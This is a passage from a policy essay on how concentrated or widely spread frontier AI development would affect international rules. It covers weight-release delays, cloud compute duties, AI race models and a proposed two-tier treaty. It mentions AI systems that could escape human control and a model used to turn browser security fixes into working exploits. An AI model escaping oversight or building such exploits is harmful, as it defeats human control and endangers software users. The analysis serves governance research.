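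Limits on releasing model weights have to take effect before publication and apply to nearly every developer. A treaty might require developers to host a model for six months before releasing its weights, so that serious problems appear while they can still withdraw it. If open models would otherwise arrive four months after the best closed ones, governments would have ten months to prepare. A permanent ban on releasing models above some level of capability would be safer, but each party would give up the customers and the independence from foreign suppliers that made open weights attractive.

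After a developer releases a model, governments can still regulate the chips people use to run it at scale. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so imposing duties on a few cloud providers would reach many users. Providers could verify their large customers' identities, report unusual workloads and cut off customers who break the rules. SB 53 and New York's similar law bind only model developers, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, whereas SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, would also have placed duties on compute providers and auditors.

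Cloud rules work best against projects that need thousands of chips, such as an attempt to run an automated laboratory on a stolen or downloaded model. They are much less effective against small-scale misuse. GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, using too little compute for any provider to single out. A user can also buy a few machines, or rent them in a country that has not adopted the rules.

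Governments can instead counter small-scale misuse by protecting the likely targets. Software makers could deliver security fixes to users before publishing the details, and companies that make DNA to order could check each order for dangerous sequences. Rules requiring these steps would apply to companies that are easy to find, and would work the same way whether three developers or 300 have a dangerous model. But the defences have to be ready before an open model catches up. A lag of four months may be long enough to patch a browser, but hospitals and power companies often take years to replace vulnerable equipment.

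## Which outcome would upset the rules more

A single hidden leader could undermine an international rule, and so could forty developers that keep getting under its threshold. Four tests seem to matter most in judging which would upset the rule more: how quickly the rule stops covering the right parties, whether anyone would notice, whether governments could repair the rule in time, and how much harm one uncovered party could do.

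The set of parties the rules cover goes out of date much faster if frontier development spreads than if it concentrates. Drafters have to keep lowering a compute threshold as training gets cheaper, and each cut brings in developers who took no part in the negotiations. Concentration mostly removes companies from the frontier, so a list of six still covers it when only one of them remains. The list fails if an unlisted company takes the lead, but that becomes less likely as the leader gets further ahead.

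Concentration is harder to notice than spread. A lead that has only begun to compound would hardly show in public test scores, and the leader can stop releasing its best models. New developers usually want customers, so they announce what they have built, and anyone can test an open model. The exception is a group that retrains a downloaded model in private, since outsiders might not discover the model until it did some damage.

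If a single developer led, the rules could be fixed quickly or not at all, depending on that developer's government. The American government needed no treaty to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but if it had wanted to protect Anthropic's lead, no other government could have imposed the restrictions instead. With forty developers in twenty countries, one government's refusal would matter less, but the others would still need time to agree, and changing the rules could not recover weights that a developer had already published.

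Neither outcome is clearly worse on these three tests. How much harm one party can do if the rules don't cover it matters more, and that depends on which danger the drafters have in mind.

### Best efforts and weakest links

The economist Scott Barrett draws a useful distinction here among public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped to pay, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). For a "best shot" good, which he later called "single best effort" in *Why cooperate?*, one country's effort is enough. Researchers in the United States developed the polio vaccines, for example, and the whole world uses them. For a "weakest link" good, the result depends on whoever contributes least. Nobody could declare smallpox eradicated while one country still had it. Barrett also puts defence against bioterrorism in this group,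 because a pathogen released in any country threatens all the others.

AI safety includes both best-effort and weakest-link problems. Finding a method for keeping very capable AI under control could be a best-effort problem, since one developer could find it and publish it. More developers would then help, since each adds another chance that somebody finds it. Restraint is a weakest-link problem, since it fails if any developer who could cause the harm doesn't hold back, and the number of developers who could cause it depends on the danger.

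Suppose only the most advanced system is dangerous, perhaps because only that system could escape human control. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes something similar in its model of two competing firms, where the risk depends only on how far the leader has gone and a rival that is almost as advanced adds none. In that case, a rule has to bind only the few developers that could build a more advanced system. Everyone else could ignore it without adding to this danger, so concentration makes the rule easier to target.

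If a fixed level of capability is enough for catastrophe, such as being able to guide a small group through making a pandemic virus, then every actor that reaches that level poses a risk, however far the leader advances. The number of such actors rises under either prediction, but it rises faster if AI development spreads, so spread would upset the rules more for this kind of danger.

Barrett also explains why a rule with many parties is harder to enforce. If two countries agree to clean up a shared lake, each can threaten to start polluting again if the other does. The threat is believable because neither gains from cleaning up alone. With many countries, a severe threat is less believable because carrying it out hurts every country that does so. Similarly, two leading AI developers could hold each other to a limit by threatening to exceed it too, but forty developers could hardly threaten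 to restart a dangerous race because one small company had cheated.

Getting every developer to stop work on a dangerous AI system is harder in one respect than eradicating smallpox was. Once every other country had eliminated the disease, the last one had a strong reason to do the same, because the whole world could then stop vaccinating. The last developer still working on a dangerous system has the opposite incentive, since it gains most when everyone else has stopped.

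### How competition affects the most advanced system

The number of developers matters even if only the most advanced system is dangerous, because rivals affect how carefully the winner works. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

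A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. Skill mostly decides the race when μ is large, but a team can win by cutting corners when μ is small.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All of them choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Beating an equally careful rival is worth *se* to it, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and it now runs a higher risk when it does, which costs it ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost, at

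*s* = μ/(*en*)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. Below that limit, doubling the number of teams halves the precautions.

The table gives the probability of disaster according to Armstrong and colleagues' formulas. Enmity is set to its maximum of 1, which means that a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

| μ | Teams | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
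|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 40 | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |
| 10 | 40 | 75% | 76% | 76% |

More teams usually mean more danger, but five teams are slightly safer than two when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team rarely beats four others. With forty teams, the competition is so close that even strong teams cut corners.

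More surprisingly, the danger tends to rise when teams know more about capabilities. When all capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners on safety whenever the runner-up is close behind. This is a problem for any rule that makes developers report their capabilities to one another. But more knowledge doesn't always increase the risk. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and μ at 0.5, the risk is 67% if everyone's capability is public and 78% if each team knows only its own.

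In the model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so a stronger team is more likely to win but not certain to. With luck included, public information is safer than private information, unless small advantages almost always decide the race.

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model also choose their precautions only once, so none can slow down after seeing a rival do so. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms can respond to each other. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a definite point. If they find out slowly enough, there are outcomes in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. A firm also has less reason to stop if it thinks its rival may be the kind that never does, and if trust is low enough, both race until disaster.

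These results conflict less than they seem to, because Armstrong and colleagues study what happens when teams learn how strong their rivals are, while Fudenberg and Koh study what happens when firms learn whether a rival has stopped. A reporting rule should therefore focus on quickly giving rivals evidence that developers are keeping to a limit. Detailed capability rankings could go to inspectors instead.

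A newer model suggests that the number of developers can even reverse a rule's effect. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide their resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. More firms again mean more speed and more danger. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good, because a rival's disaster would hurt them anyway.

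Giving each firm more resources increases the danger when there are more firms than that number and reduces it when there are fewer. UChicago Harris (2026), describing the work, explains that when there are few firms, extra resources may let them spend more on safety as well as on capability. By the same logic, a cap on each developer's compute could reduce the danger with forty developers and increase it with two. A rule could therefore start doing harm as the number of frontier developers fell, even if it still covered the right parties.

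None of these models shows for certain how real companies would behave. Firms may also hold back to learn from a rival's mistakes, as Choi, Jeon and Menicucci point out in *AI Safety and Competition* (2026). A team far behind may not give up as calmly as Armstrong and colleagues assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that trailing players take more risks, although this comes from an exploratory analysis of a short game in which players risked only their own losses.

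### A few leaders and many followers

Both predictions can come true. Cheaper training gives more developers access to a given level of performance and raises the performance each can reach, so one or two developers could pull ahead while dozens reach last year's level. Public measurements already look a little like this.

This mixed outcome would probably upset a single-threshold rule more than either pure outcome. In the earlier example, one developer has reached a score of 130 and fifteen, including that one, have reached at least 100. If 100 is enough to be dangerous, a rule that starts at 130 covers the leader and misses fourteen other dangerous companies. A rule that starts at 100 covers all fifteen, but duties strict enough to restrain the leader could bankrupt a start-up, and lighter duties would hardly restrain the leader.

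It also combines the dangers. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's precautions matter compared with the winner's. Followers' precautions matter a great deal if last year's level of AI capability is enough to cause a catastrophe. A wide gap may not make the race safer either. Emery-Xu and colleagues also describe an earlier model in which a larger gap reduces the risk between mild rivals but increases it between bitter ones.

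The leader could help, though, because it would have a dangerous capability before the followers did and could use that time to find and repair the weaknesses their models would later exploit. A single best effort would then counter a weakest-link danger, much as one country's vaccine protects people in countries that can't control a disease. This would work only if the leader shared what it found.

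### A rule with two tiers

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* argues that broad cooperation must not weaken the accountability of the leading developers and their governments. A two-tier rule could be designed to provide both.

The upper tier would cover any developer with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest one, whether or not it had released a model. At the end of 2025, the threshold would have been about 174,000 H100-equivalents, and the tier would have included all five of the largest American developers. They would report on their internal models every 90 days, admit outside evaluators and accept any agreed limit on the pace of development. The threshold would rise with the largest developer's compute, so the group would stay small.

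The lower tier would cover anyone who trains, adapts or publishes a model that can do any task on a list of dangerous tasks. They would have to test each model before release and host it for six months before publishing any weights. Cloud providers, software makers and DNA suppliers would also have duties.

A list of tasks can go out of date just as a list of companies can. Barrett gives an example from public health. When SARS broke out in China, the international health regulations required countries to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever, so China did not violate them by keeping the outbreak secret. The lower tier would therefore need both the list and a general duty to report any new ability that could kill many people.

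It could also adopt the World Health Organization's approach, in which regulations bind every member state that doesn't explicitly reject them. That would bring in countries before they had a capable developer. To keep them in, the leading countries could offer defensive tools and access to chips, and withhold the chips from countries that left. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals similarly paid developing countries' extra costs and restricted trade with countries outside it.

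Suppose a company sells models that look no better than its rivals' but has a far better one that it uses only for research. The upper tier covers the company because of its chips, so withholding the model doesn't exempt it. That coverage is valuable because secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. In a second model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show that the longer a firm can hide its internal progress, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to break a mutual limit.

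Reports every 90 days would shorten that delay, but perhaps not enough. If the leader's methods improve sixfold a year and its compute grows fivefold, its effective compute grows about 2.3-fold between reports. If automation doubles the pace of research, so that methods improve 36-fold a year, effective compute grows 3.6-fold between reports, and the company would have to report every 59 days to keep the increase at 2.3-fold. The rule would also not cover a leader that needed less than a tenth of the largest developer's chips. That seems unlikely while experiments take so much compute, but it becomes more likely if AI researchers learn to make progress with fewer experiments.

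If thirty developers reached a fixed, dangerous level of capability, the upper tier would do little, since most of them have too few chips to qualify. The lower tier would formally cover all thirty. Assessing each one once, as thoroughly as METR assessed Anthropic, would take about 16 person-years of skilled work, which is manageable. Quarterly assessments would take four times as much.

Compliance is the greater problem. If each developer had a 98% chance of following the rules for a year, independently of the others, there would be only a 55% chance that all thirty did. The lower tier could delay the spread of the capability and give hospitals, software makers and DNA suppliers time to prepare, but it couldn't be the only protection. It is still better than a single frontier threshold, which would not have covered most of these developers.

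The rule does worst if the leader publishes its weights. If the leader obeys the lower tier, governments get six months' warning. If it publishes anyway, thousands of people have the most capable model within days, and the lower tier then applies to thousands of parties that nobody can list. The upper tier would still cover the companies with enough chips to run the most copies, but a small group might need only one copy to do something catastrophic. The result would be the same if someone stole the weights and published them, even if every developer obeyed the rule.

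Drafters could reduce this risk by linking the tiers. An upper-tier developer might be allowed to publish a model only when several others had matched it and the likely targets had defences against it, so that publishing it would add little danger. The drawback is that small developers and countries without their own models would wait longer for the best open ones.

### Whether the rules would change the outcome

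Rules also help determine the number of developers, which this section has so far treated as an outside influence on rules. Heavy requirements above a threshold can keep newcomers out, and critics of slowing frontier AI warn that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies. A limit on the leader alone lets followers catch up, and a ban on publishing weights slows them down. The two-tier rule would give a developer with 9% of the leader's compute a reason to stay at that share.

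If rules affect the outcome strongly enough, drafters shouldn't simply forecast an outcome and write a rule for it, because the rule itself could make the forecast come true or fail.

Nuclear weapons offer a partial test. At a press conference in March 1963, President Kennedy said there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*). He feared that a president in the 1970s could face as many as 25 countries with nuclear weapons. Only six countries had set off a nuclear explosion by 1975, and nine have nuclear weapons today.

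People who think rules work can point out that Kennedy's forecast applied only "unless we are successful". That August, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning tests everywhere except underground, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. But the treaties may not be why so few countries have the bomb. The forecast may have been too high, and many countries had little use for a bomb or relied on an ally's. Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* describes the superpowers as also using threats and bribes on individual states. The history is better evidence for a combination of rules, pressure and protection than for treaties alone.

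It also shows that rules can limit spread without restraining the leaders. A Quincy Institute brief distinguishes horizontal spread, to new countries, from vertical growth, in existing arsenals. The number of nuclear states stayed low, but the global stock of warheads kept growing until the mid-1980s. An AI agreement could easily have the same bias, because the leading countries would write it. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* reports that in May 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington and Beijing would establish a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. If that worked, it would limit spread while leaving both countries free to race.

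One of Kennedy's arguments applies well to AI. He noted that a country might test only 10 or 15 times and get a weapon far inferior to the superpowers', but still two or three times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. A given capability is no less dangerous because somebody else has a better one.

The comparison with nuclear weapons fails in other ways. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large plants to produce, whereas a trained AI model can be copied onto a hard drive. Some AI companies publish their models to attract customers, which no government does with its bombs, and an AI model can help design the next one, which a bomb can't. Most parties to an AI rule would be companies with paying users, and they would lose far more by giving up the technology than most countries lost by giving up a bomb they had never built.

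AI may differ most from nuclear weapons in how fast it spreads. Kennedy worried that the number of nuclear powers would rise from four to fifteen or more over twelve years, which left time to negotiate, ratify and build an inspection system. Only one developer had reached GPT-5's level of capability in August 2025, but at least six had reached it less than nine months later. Rules might slow the next such spread, but only if they were in force before the first developer reached the new level.
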